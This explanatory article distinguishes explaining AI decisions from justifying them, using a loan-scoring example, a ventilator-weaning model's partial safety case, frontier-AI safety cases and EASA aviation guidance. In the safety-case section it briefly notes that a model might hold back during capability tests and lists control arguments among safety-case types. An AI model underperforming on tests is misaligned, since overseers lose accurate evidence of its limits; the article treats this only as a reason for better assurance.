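# Explanation and justification of AI decisions in safety cases for regulators

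## Explaining a decision and arguing that it is acceptable

An explanation of a decision that an artificial intelligence (AI) system made or influenced describes how the system produced its output. A justification is an argument that the output, or the system as a whole, is acceptable by some standard, such as a law or a limit on risk. In industries where failures can kill people, such as nuclear power and aviation, the justification is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Researchers, governments and AI developers have recently been adapting safety cases to the most capable AI models.

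*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it by the purpose of each. To explain a decision is to tell someone what actually happened in the decision process so that they understand it. To justify it is to give reasons why it is legitimate that the person affected could find reasonable even when the result goes against them. Everyday speech does not separate the two, so a bank clerk who "explains" a refused loan may be recounting what the computer did, defending the decision, or both.

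Other definitions are similar. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, a justification covers why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a narrower definition, in which a justification gives reasons to believe that a prediction is correct. This definition does not cover whether a decision based on the prediction is acceptable. A lender can be right that an applicant will probably default and still be wrong to refuse her, for instance if the law forbids the ground on which it relied.

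The distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it goes back at least to the expert systems of the early 1980s, which gave advice by applying rules taken from human specialists. William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) was one of the first systems to make this distinction, according to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). Earlier programs could translate their rules into English to show what they had done, but they could not give the reasons for the rules, because programmers had not included those reasons in the code. Swartout used a second program to write the advisory program from a store of medical facts and principles, and to record each step. When a doctor asked why the advisory program had lowered a dose, XPLAIN could trace the rule back to the medical knowledge behind it. The problem is harder in modern machine learning because nobody writes the rules.

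### A refused loan

Tajouri and colleagues work with an invented lender. A model trained on past borrowers estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, as a number between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone whose number exceeds a threshold. One applicant has a monthly income of 900 euros, a steady job and two recent defaults. To account for her score they use SHAP, a method that splits a model's output into one contribution for each input. The split starts from a base value, which is the model's average output across the whole dataset:

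score = base value + income + recent defaults + job

0.8 = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1

The paper uses a letter for the threshold in this example. If the threshold is 0.6, a value from another of the paper's examples, the lender refuses the loan.

The sum is a fair explanation. The applicant's score started at the risk of an average borrower, her defaults and low income pushed it up, and her job pulled it down a little. But the sum has limits even as an explanation. SHAP is a post-hoc method, which means it works after the fact, from the model's inputs and outputs. The contributions always add up to the score by construction, so a correct total doesn't show that SHAP has divided it correctly. The 0.3 also doesn't show how a clean record would have changed her score. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, which is under the threshold, but a contribution measures distance from the average, and if the model's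 inputs interact, a clean record could change the other contributions too. To find out, someone has to run the model again with altered inputs. The result is a counterfactual explanation, such as "The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had an income of 1,200 euros and no defaults in the past year."

If the threshold were 0.85, the lender would approve the loan, but every number in the sum would stay the same. The sum therefore can't show whether 0.6 is the right threshold.

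People have to justify the threshold with arguments about money, risk and fairness. As a crude calculation, suppose the lender earns *g* on a loan that is repaid and loses *L* on one that is not. If the probability of default is *p*, lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). A threshold of 0.6 therefore suits a lender that earns one and a half times as much on a good loan as it loses on a bad one. Few consumer lenders earn that much, so anyone defending 0.6 will need another reason, perhaps a wish to widen access to credit. Someone worried about borrowers sinking into debt would argue for a lower threshold and more refusals.

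McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion from safety engineering in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. They argue that explanation methods describe a model but do not supply good reasons for a decision. A feature carries a large weight because it helped the model produce accurate results in training. The reasons why it *should* carry that weight have to come from the people who chose the data and decided which errors were acceptable.

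Tajouri and colleagues also give an example of how the lender might justify the decision. The lender could say that the threshold follows its credit policy, which exists to protect applicants from financial risks they cannot bear. It could add that it set the threshold using statistical models and regulatory guidance, and that people who fall just short can be offered another product or reassessed later. This counts as a justification because a reasonable person could accept it while disliking the outcome, but a regulator would want to see the statistical models before judging whether it is a good one.

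### Whose standard counts

Hénin and Le Métayer had already separated explanation from justification in *Beyond Explainability* (2022). According to Tajouri and colleagues, they hold that an explanation is descriptive and gives the person asking knowledge about the system, without referring to anything outside it. A justification is normative, and must refer to something outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm, by which the outcome can be called good. Justifying the refused loan would mean citing a rule, such as a 45 percent debt-to-income ceiling that the lender takes from consumer-credit regulation.

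Tajouri and colleagues disagree. They hold that a justification does not need an external norm and is essentially a search for the recipient's reasoned assent, an idea they take from Chaïm Perelman's theory of argumentation. Borrowing from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they describe four bases on which people explain or justify, of which compliance with norms is only one. The others are technical soundness, sincerely held values, and an open exchange of arguments.

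Both views of justification appeal to some kind of standard, so they are closer than they look. A lender who defends its model by its accuracy appeals to a scientific standard, and values that lender and applicant share are a kind of standard too. The views differ on whether meeting an external norm is enough, or whether the people affected must also accept that norm as settling the matter. The 2026 paper illustrates the difference with a case study of Parcoursup, the platform through which France has handled applications for first-year university places since 2018. Its designers defend it as compliant with the law that created it and with data-protection rules. Rejected applicants mostly do not dispute that, but they believe that a good student deserves the course of her choice, and about 23,000 appeals arrive each year. If meeting an external norm is enough, the ministry has justified its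 refusals. Tajouri and colleagues conclude that it has tried and failed, because the applicants do not accept that the norms it cites settle the matter.

For a regulator, the external standard is the safer test. Tajouri and colleagues ask for assent after reasoned deliberation, which rules out a veto by anyone who is merely aggrieved. But an inspector cannot check a deliberation that never took place, while she can check whether a system meets a written limit. Tajouri and colleagues' account adds that the written limit needs defending too, because someone chose 45 percent just as someone chose 0.6.

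### One decision or the whole system

A local explanation, such as the sum for the refused applicant, concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across all cases. Justifications can also be local or global, so a person might ask the lender for four different things.

| | Explain | Justify |
|---|---|---|
| **This refusal** | The score was 0.8, over the threshold of 0.6. Two recent defaults added 0.3 and low income 0.2; a steady job took off 0.1. | With this income and two defaults, the loan would probably have left the applicant with a debt she could not carry, and nothing in her circumstances calls for an exception to the policy. |
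| **The scoring system** | Across all applicants, recent defaults move the score most (0.55 on average, up or down), then income (0.35), then employment (0.22). | Refusing above 0.6 strikes a defensible balance between bad debts and access to credit, the estimates are accurate enough for that purpose, and the system complies with the law. |

An explanation or justification of a model in general seldom serves for a particular decision. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that income may carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decides a particular case, so a global explanation can mislead a person who asks about her own case. Justifications have the same problem. In one of the dialogues that Tajouri and colleagues invent, a loan applicant replies that her defaults came from a short illness and that she has since repaid everything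 on time. If that is true, refusing her may be wrong even though the rule is sound for borrowers in general.

The relevant cell depends on who is asking. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the reasons for it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that seeing how the system works does not give her those reasons. A developer looking for bugs needs the left-hand column. An authority deciding whether the lender may use the system needs the bottom right-hand cell, and may use the other three as evidence.

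### When one succeeds and the other fails

An explanation can be accurate even when the decision it explains is unacceptable. Górski gives the example of a method that lists an applicant's age, 55, as contributing 40 percent towards a refusal. If this is accurate, it succeeds as an explanation, but the applicant could also use it in court as evidence of discrimination.

The opposite failure is harder to spot. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant living outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it prefers to hire nearby to support the local economy and strengthen community ties, but its real purpose may be to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse districts. An explanation of the software would not expose this purpose, because it would show only that the software filters by address, which the company already admits.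 The company conceals why it chose the rule, a decision people made before the software ran. Records of how the company settled on the rule would help, as would a comparison with a poorer district equally close to the office. If the company were selecting for distance, applicants from that district would pass the filter too.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. Tajouri and colleagues cite research by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie (2024) on admission to French master's programmes, where regulations forbid selection by grades. The head of one law programme said that candidates are selected by grades anyway. The admissions platform then records a rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory" and gives this as the reason for rejection, since those admitted were marked "excellent". One interview cannot establish how common the practice is, but it shows that a stated reason can differ from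 the real one even in a system whose formal rules are in order.

Explanations can also persuade people to accept a decision without showing that it is acceptable. *Explaining Explanations in AI* repeats a warning that post-hoc methods may attribute a decision to a more acceptable feature than the one that drove it, and adds that reasons that look rational can discourage people from contesting the decision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives a similar example of an appeal to authority, in which the makers of a medical program say that the best physicians in the country contributed to it. This may persuade users to trust the program without telling them where it goes wrong.

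This partly undermines Górski's own position that applicants need justification and that technical explanation does little for them. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, how someone in fact arrived at a result, and the context of justification, the reasons that support it. He writes that nobody asks a judge for the firing patterns of her neurons; the parties want facts, law and an argument connecting them. This is largely right for court judgments, because a higher court can test the written reasons against the law regardless of what went on in the judge's mind. He also has evidence that lawyers shown the output of explanation methods did not know how to interpret it. But where a justification includes a claim about what the system does, such as that it ignores ethnicity, somebody has to find out whether the claim is true. An auditor could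 do this instead of the applicant, and an explanation that baffles a layperson may be the right evidence for an auditor.

### The safety case

Safety engineers have long had to justify whole systems to sceptical outsiders. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, they once did this by showing that a design followed the rules for its type. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach gave companies little reason to think comprehensively about the dangers of their own systems, and the safety case developed as the alternative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The paper uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose systems.

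On their account, a safety case has four components. The objectives state what must be true for the system to be safe enough, for example that the risk of some harm stays below a given figure. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, starting from the presumption that it is unsafe. The evidence is the test results, expert judgements and other material that support the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are in place, so a case for a model available only to vetted customers does not cover the same model once anyone can download it.

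A developer typically writes a safety case to inform a decision about whether to build, deploy or license a system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case, which then goes to the decision-maker, who may be a board of directors or a regulator. In nuclear power and rail, a regulator has to approve a safety case before granting certain licences. Buhl and colleagues write that AI developers should be able to "explain" why they think their systems are safe enough. In the terms used for the loan, they are asking for a justification of the whole system.

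Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. In one common notation, claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), a claim is a statement that can be true or false, an argument gives the reason why the items beneath a claim are enough to support it, and evidence sits at the ends of the branches. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a general-purpose model that anyone with a free account can use. Arranged in CAE, its main parts might look like this:

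- **Claim:** in this deployment, the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
  - **Argument:** a model that could not cause such an event even if it tried does not pose that risk, and causing one would take a capability beyond at least one of a set of red lines.
    - **Claim:** the red lines cover the ways in which the model could cause such an event, and experts have drawn them low enough.
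      - **Evidence:** a report identifying the risks; a consultation of experts.
    - **Claim:** the model crosses none of the red lines today.
      - **Evidence:** results of capability tests; a report by outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour.
    - **Claim:** the model will stay below them for a year, even as users find better ways of prompting it and connecting it to tools.
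      - **Evidence:** an extrapolation of capability trends.

A reader can disagree with a specific part of such a tree. For example, someone may accept the test results but think the red lines are too lenient, which is the same kind of disagreement as the one over 0.6, with more at stake. AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set capability thresholds and commit the company to safeguards for models that cross them. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must show both that the developer followed its framework and why following it keeps the risk acceptable, including why the thresholds are appropriate.

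Critics have long said that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that, although most practitioners believe safety cases work, there is little empirical evidence that they do. They offer their own sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case built on it would be sound.

The argument at the top of the tree can take several forms. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguish four types:

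- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the system might be able to cause one, but the measures around it would prevent that.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one despite those measures, but it would not behave in that way.
- Deference: AI advisers whose judgement people have good grounds to trust conclude that the system is safe.

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that a safety case for models at the time could rely on the argument that they were unable to cause serious harm, but that much more dangerous models would need arguments based on safeguards or the model's expected behavior.

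These types of argument depend on explanation to different degrees. All the evidence in the tree above comes from experts, forecasts or behavioural evidence, which is what people observe a system doing in tests or in use. None of it is explanatory evidence, an account of how the model produces its outputs. If a model might hold back during tests, a study of its internal workings could support the claim that the results show its real limits. An argument from trustworthiness depends more on such an account, because it concerns what a model would do in situations that nobody has tried. So the question to ask about each claim in any safety case or risk report is whether it rests on explanatory evidence or on test results, safeguards, a track record or compliance with a rule.

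## A hospital system for taking patients off ventilators

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case contains no explanatory evidence. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case that includes some. Three of the authors worked at the University of York and one at Bradford Royal Infirmary. Their system advises intensive-care doctors on when a patient no longer needs a ventilator. It was a research example, and no hospital had used it when the paper came out.

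### The decision and the model

Patients who cannot breathe unaided need a ventilator, which pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. Doctors have to decide when to take the tube out, a step called extubation. A patient whose tube is removed too early may urgently need it again, but leaving it in too long causes needless discomfort and a continuing risk of pneumonia. *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) reports that hospitals have no agreed protocol for this decision, and cites research in which extubation failed in up to a quarter of patients.

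According to that earlier paper, the team built the model from a public database of one Boston hospital's records, starting with 8,860 admissions and keeping 2,299. Most of those excluded, 4,643, were patients whose records lacked a usable value for at least one of the 25 features the model needs. The team also removed patients who had died in hospital, because their deaths could have had causes unrelated to the ventilator. They removed another 249 whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. Doctors may have extubated these patients too early, and the team did not want the model to learn from that.

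The model is a convolutional neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of filters learned from data. It takes in features such as age, heart rate, level of sedation and ventilator settings, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the next hour. A number above 0.5 means the patient should stay on the ventilator.

In 2021 the team reported an accuracy of 86 percent. This figure combines two errors with different consequences, advising extubation too early and advising it too late. It also seems to be measured over hourly predictions. A patient on a ventilator for three days would receive 72 predictions, about ten of them wrong, although the errors probably cluster in the hours when doctors also find the decision hard.

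Jia and colleagues compare the network with simpler models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network reached 0.923. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs in a form people can read directly, reached 0.827, and a decision tree reached 0.808. They hold that developers should prefer a readable model when it performs about as well. No readable model did, so they chose the network and used post-hoc methods to explain it.

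### What the explanation methods revealed

The team used one of these methods to settle a question about the training data. They trained one network without the patients whose extubation had failed and another with them, then picked a test case on which the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off. To find out why, the team used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training record counted slightly more:

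influence of record *z* = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the model's error on a case, and ∇L measures how that error responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H describes how the average training error curves around the trained model. A positive result means that giving *z* more weight would worsen the prediction for the test case. With this formula, the team doesn't have to retrain the network once for every record they might remove.

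Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients with failed extubations, and among the most influential records from such patients, more were harmful than helpful, so the team left these patients out. The evidence is thin. It comes from a single test case, which the team picked because the networks disagreed on it. Patients with failed extubations also made up about a tenth of the pool (249 of 2,548 admissions). If they stayed about as long as other patients, one or two of any 15 records would be theirs by chance.

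In the 2021 paper, before dividing the data into training and test sets, Jia and colleagues removed the patients whose extubation failed. The test set therefore contains none of them, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how the model performs on the patients most likely to have been harmed by premature extubation.

Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT to see which features the network relies on. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input, and gives each feature a share of the difference. Sedation level had the highest average score across the dataset, followed by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking fitted clinicians' expectations and largely matched a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

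This is somewhat reassuring, but the test was not demanding. The team had chosen the 25 features using the medical literature and clinical judgement, so the model had few implausible features to rely on. The result for ethnicity is more informative because the model could have used it, but an average score near zero is compatible with a large effect on a few patients. Changing the recorded ethnicity and running the model again would test directly for such an effect.

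Doctors set the ventilator's mode, and they may switch to one that allows spontaneous breathing once they already think the patient is recovering. If so, the network may partly be predicting the doctors' next decision from the mode they chose. It would still score well on data from the same hospital, but it would add less to the doctors' judgement than one would expect from the AUC.

The team's counterfactuals point the same way. They used DiCE, a tool that searches for changes to the inputs that would reverse a prediction, on the record of a 78-year-old woman. The model's output for her was 0.93, so its advice was to keep her on the ventilator. DiCE produced three altered versions of her record:

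| | Actual record | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed | | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Pressure at the end of a breath | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spontaneous breathing trial | No result | Successful | Successful | Successful |
| Model's output | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

All three versions also change the ventilator's mode. In a spontaneous breathing trial, which is often the last check before extubation, the patient breathes with little or no help for at least half an hour. The 2021 paper presents the model as a way to prompt doctors to begin such a trial. If the model usually classifies a patient as ready only after a successful trial, the prompt would come too late.

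Jia and colleagues also use these counterfactuals as evidence of robustness, meaning that small changes to the inputs do not reverse the prediction. They write that at least five features had to change for this patient. But finding a reversal with five changes proves only that five are enough. Showing that at least five are needed would require ruling out every change to four or fewer features, perhaps with the mathematical verification methods they mention elsewhere in the paper. They acknowledge that one patient is too few to show that the model is robust.

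### The safety argument

The team drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which produces the same kind of tree as CAE but calls the claims "goals". They divided the top claim by phases of development:

- **Claim:** the model meets its safety requirement, which is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".
  - **Claim:** the data are correctly formatted, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant.
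    - *Left undeveloped.*
  - **Claim:** the choice of algorithm took account of both performance and explainability.
    - **Claim:** the network outperforms models that people can read directly.
      - **Evidence:** the AUC comparison.
  - **Claim:** the training reflects the safety requirement.
    - **Claim:** the choice between the trained networks respects the requirement.
      - **Evidence:** the influence functions. *The claim above needs more.*
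  - **Claim:** verification and validation show that the model meets the requirement.
    - **Claim:** the software is technically sound.
      - *Left undeveloped.*
    - **Claim:** the model performs well.
      - **Evidence:** the AUC comparison again.
    - **Claim:** the model is clinically valid.
      - **Claim:** it is robust.
        - **Claim:** the method for generating counterfactuals is a reasonable choice.
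          - **Evidence:** the team's reasons for using DiCE.
        - **Claim:** the counterfactuals show robustness for one patient.
          - **Evidence:** the three altered records. *The claim of robustness needs more.*
      - **Claim:** its predictions have a valid clinical basis.
        - **Claim:** the method for scoring features is a reasonable choice.
          - **Evidence:** the team's reasons for using DeepLIFT.
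        - **Claim:** clinical evidence supports the scores.
          - **Evidence:** the ranking, which the team compared with the literature and clinicians' opinions.

Explanation matters most for the claim that the model's predictions have a valid clinical basis. This claim is about how the model reaches its predictions, so it needs explanatory evidence. Test results alone cannot establish it, because a model can be accurate at one hospital while relying on something peculiar to that hospital.

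The claims about performance rest on test results, which an account of the model's features could not replace. The paper also sees no role for explanation methods in showing that the software is technically sound, and leaves that to ordinary software engineering. Explanation would not be enough to establish the top claim either. Doctors might agree that sedation deserves the highest score and still not know how often the model would have them remove a tube too soon. The argument also gives no number for "timely", so a regulator could not tell from it how many premature extubations would be too many.

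Jia and colleagues accept that explanation methods only describe a model, and leave clinicians to judge whether its behaviour is right. The ranking of features explains the model, and the clinicians justify one aspect of it by comparing the ranking with medical evidence. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but not sufficient. They add that their evidence does not justify using the model on patients, and that such a justification will often require clinical trials.

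### When the explanation does not match the model

The argument also assumes that the explanations are accurate. LIME, another widely used post-hoc method, shows how an explanation can go wrong. It takes a single case, tries variations on it and fits a simpler model, usually a linear one, to the results. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere.

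Suppose that an invented model calculates a patient's risk from the air pressure *p*, and that the risk is lowest at a pressure of 8:

risk = (*p* − 8)² / 100

For a patient at a pressure of 12, the risk is 0.16. The straight line that fits best very close to that point is:

risk ≈ 0.16 + 0.08(*p* − 12)

At a pressure of 11, the model gives a risk of 0.09 and the line gives 0.08, so the line explains the model well near that pressure. At a pressure of 2, the model gives 0.36 and the line gives −0.64, which is impossible because a risk can't be negative. A doctor who took the line as a description of the whole model would wrongly conclude that lower pressure is always safer.

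DeepLIFT's scores depend on a reference input rather than on a line fitted to nearby cases. The team set each feature in the reference to its lowest value in the dataset, a combination that probably no living patient has had. A different reference could produce a different ranking. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) lists further problems with post-hoc methods, which can arise even when an explanation closely reproduces the model's outputs. The methods don't capture causes, a slight change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and several quite different explanations can fit equally well, with no way of choosing between them.

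A safety claim that rests on such a method therefore also requires the explanation to be faithful across all the cases that the claim covers. In the ventilator argument, this premise belongs under the claim that DeepLIFT is a reasonable choice, but the evidence there consists of reasons for preferring DeepLIFT to simpler methods that break down on networks of this kind. The paper gives no measurement of how faithfully DeepLIFT described this network. The team could check this by scrambling the highest-scoring features and seeing whether the model's predictions get much worse. Without such a check, the team has shown only that one method's summary of the model looks clinically sensible. If the summary were wrong, the claim of a valid clinical basis would lose its main support, although the AUC would not change.

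Researchers do not agree on how to grade explanation methods, which makes the premise harder to defend. Jia and colleagues cite two evaluations of methods for images. A method based on simple gradients passed the tests in one but did not stand out in the other.

### The right method, context and format

Ward and Habli offer a template for arguing that an explanation is good enough for its role in a safety case. Anyone using it has to show that "the right interpretability method and format are used in the right context", where context means time, setting and audience. The method must give the kind of explanation the situation requires and be faithful enough to the model, and the audience must be able to understand the format. They treat faithfulness and the audience's satisfaction as separate things to measure, since a convincing explanation can be false.

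Ward and Habli apply the template to a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease from scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians receive the map with the diagnosis. Because they normally work in the same order, they can follow the system's overall logic without an explanation of either network. Ward and Habli rightly call this faithful, because the map is a real step in the process. A clinician who sees a bad map knows to distrust the diagnosis, but if the map is good and the diagnosis is wrong, she has no explanation of the second network's error.

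The ventilator study is incomplete by the standard of this template. Its averages over all patients may suit a regulator, but a doctor at the bedside needs an explanation for one patient within the hour. Jia and colleagues suggest giving the doctor feature scores and counterfactuals for individual patients, but they had not tried these on a ward. Counterfactuals could confuse the doctor. For example, the first altered record in the table raises the patient's breathing rate from 24 to 26 and lowers the patient's blood oxygen pressure, and a doctor would not normally aim for either.

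### AMLAS

The ventilator argument covers only part of what a full safety case for a machine-learning component needs. York researchers had already published a method for building one. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, wanted to give developers a way to establish justified confidence in such components. The developers begin with the safety requirements of the whole system, which for a hospital includes its staff and procedures, and then work through six stages:

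1. Define the component's role and the setting in which the safety claims apply.
2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data for training and testing suit those requirements.
4. Train the model and justify how it was done.
5. Verify that the model meets its requirements on data that it did not see in training.
6. Check that it still meets the system's requirements once it is part of that system.

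Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a partly written argument with blanks for the system's details. After a failure at one stage, the developers may have to return to an earlier one. For instance, if the model fails verification in certain conditions, they may need to collect more data.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the method with the same six-stage structure and reports applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace. It says AMLAS is mainly for traditional components such as image classifiers, not generative models such as large language models, so a hospital could not use it unchanged to assure a chatbot.

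AMLAS does not make explanation compulsory. Its standard argument about the model's requirements covers performance and robustness, and developers can add other requirements. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in 2023, recommends that manufacturers consider explainability explicitly in each case.

### Whether acceptable use needs an explanation

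Babic and colleagues go further and argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the ethical use of a medical algorithm. One of their examples is a palliative-care model developed at Stanford, which uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months. Explaining how the model made the prediction does not answer the ethical question of whether to tell patients at all, given how the information might disrupt their lives. Their other example is an algorithm for allocating donated organs. A central question there is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable, and answering it requires moral reasons.

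They are right that explanation is not sufficient. They imagine an algorithm that lowers a patient's chance of receiving an organ because the patient drives a red sports car. Understanding that algorithm would be a reason to reject it.

Their argument that explanation is unnecessary relies on a comparison with paracetamol, which doctors and patients have trusted for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. People trust medicines because of clinical trials and the institutions that approve them. The authors say people can similarly trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if they cannot understand it.

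This leaves open how anyone would know the model is reliable. Validation can measure how a model performs on cases like those in the data, but it cannot identify which untested situations will make the model fail. Paterson and colleagues note that developers of a road-sign detector cannot supply every possible input. NHS Digital warns that a high score may mean little for rare conditions with few data.

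The ventilator study's test set had 231 admissions, all from the hospital that supplied the training data. If one patient in a hundred had a condition that made the model unreliable, a test set of that size would contain two or three such patients on average, and about one test set in ten would contain none. Even if the model failed on every one of them, its overall accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point.

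Drug trials also leave out some patients, but paracetamol works in much the same way in Boston and Bradford, whereas a model's inputs change with a hospital's equipment, habits and record-keeping. An explanation can help people anticipate failures that such changes might cause. If the ventilator model relies on breathing trials, it may do badly in a hospital that runs fewer of them or records them elsewhere. Tests on the Boston data would not have revealed this weakness, which remains a suspicion until somebody tests for it. Ward and Habli write that explanations of a whole model allow people to reason about all possible future outcomes, but an approximate explanation allows this only where it is faithful to the model, and it is least likely to be faithful far from the data.

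One of Babic and colleagues' own examples also depends on knowing why a system produces its results. During a flu outbreak, doctors follow a rule of treating the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. Babic and colleagues say that whether the rule is still justified may depend on the cause. The White patients may really be sicker, or the assessment may miss sickness in Black patients. Somebody has to find out which, but they might be able to do so by following up the patients who were refused treatment, without looking inside the model.

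A safety case does not strictly need explanations. A hospital could run its own trial, watch for changes in the data and limit how staff act on the model's advice. For the ventilator model, an obvious limit is to require a successful breathing trial before anyone removes a tube, whatever the model's output. If the model wrongly predicted that a patient was ready, the result would then often be an unnecessary half-hour trial instead of a failed extubation. The published part of the safety argument does not include this safeguard, although it might prevent more harm than any of the explanations.

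## Aviation rules that ask for explanations as well as assurance

A hospital could use the ventilator model safely without explaining it if it had enough other evidence and safeguards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and aviation equipment, asks for explanations anyway. In its main document on the subject, a concept paper on machine-learning applications (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system and sets separate objectives for it, alongside those for data, training and testing.

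These objectives are not yet binding. The concept paper sets out what EASA is likely to expect of companies, although EASA may also refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA published its first formal proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-neutral and says they include transparency and human oversight. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that it was the first part of a two-stage proposal and that the public had three months to comment.

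In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still lists NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and mentions no adopted rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds more autonomous systems and further AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August.

### How much authority the system has

EASA classifies AI systems by who makes a decision and who carries it out.

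| Level | Who decides and acts | New explanations for the user? |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The person does both, and the system supplies information. | No. Existing rules on design for human users are enough. |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The person does both, and the system helps her choose. | Yes |
| 2A: cooperation | The system can decide and act within a fixed division of tasks. The person can override it. | Yes |
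| 2B: collaboration | The person and the system can also redistribute tasks as they go. The person can override it. | Yes |
| 3A and 3B: advanced automation | The system decides and acts. A person monitors it remotely (3A) or has no part in the operation (3B). | Issue 02 gives no guidance for this level. |

A cockpit display that points out nearby aircraft belongs to Level 1A. EASA's example of Level 2B is a descent in which the system manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot handles attitude and trim. EASA asks for more explanation as the system's authority grows, because people become less aware of the logic behind decisions they no longer make.

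EASA expects explanations for engineers at every level of authority, and how much it asks for depends mainly on how serious a failure would be. The developer of the traffic display would not have to give the pilot any new explanations, but would still have to give some to the people who certify the display.

Some tools may be exempt from most of these requirements. In its September paper, EASA suggests that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. For example, if an inspector examines every X-ray of a component herself, nobody has to rely on a program that also looks for cracks.

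### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, at a suitable time and level of detail, about how an application produces its results. EASA's concept paper sets nine explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, for people other than the system's users.

The applicant, usually the company seeking approval, first lists who needs explanations and what for. The purposes should at least include strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, finding any remaining bias, and checking that the model has no unintended behaviours. Under EXP-03, the applicant should then "identify and document the methods at AI/ML item and/or output level" that meet those needs. Item-level explanations cover the model itself (global), while output-level explanations cover individual outputs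 (local).

EASA refers applicants to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report it produced with the company Daedalean, for methods that suit image-processing networks. One method is to find the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network. Another is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected an output. Like the ventilator team's feature scores, saliency maps can look sensible without being faithful to the model. None of the nine objectives requires the applicant to measure faithfulness, although the definition calls for reliable information.

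Only the first three objectives are about choosing explanation methods. The other six cover confidence, monitoring and recording, and a company could meet them without knowing how its model works. Under EXP-04, for example, the system should "deliver an indication of the level of confidence in the AI/ML constituent output". If these confidence levels are well calibrated, about 950 of every 1,000 outputs marked 95 percent will be right. A confidence level helps people decide how much to rely on an output, but it does not describe how the network produced it. EXP-05 to EXP-07 call for monitors that check whether the inputs, outputs and confidence levels stay within set limits.

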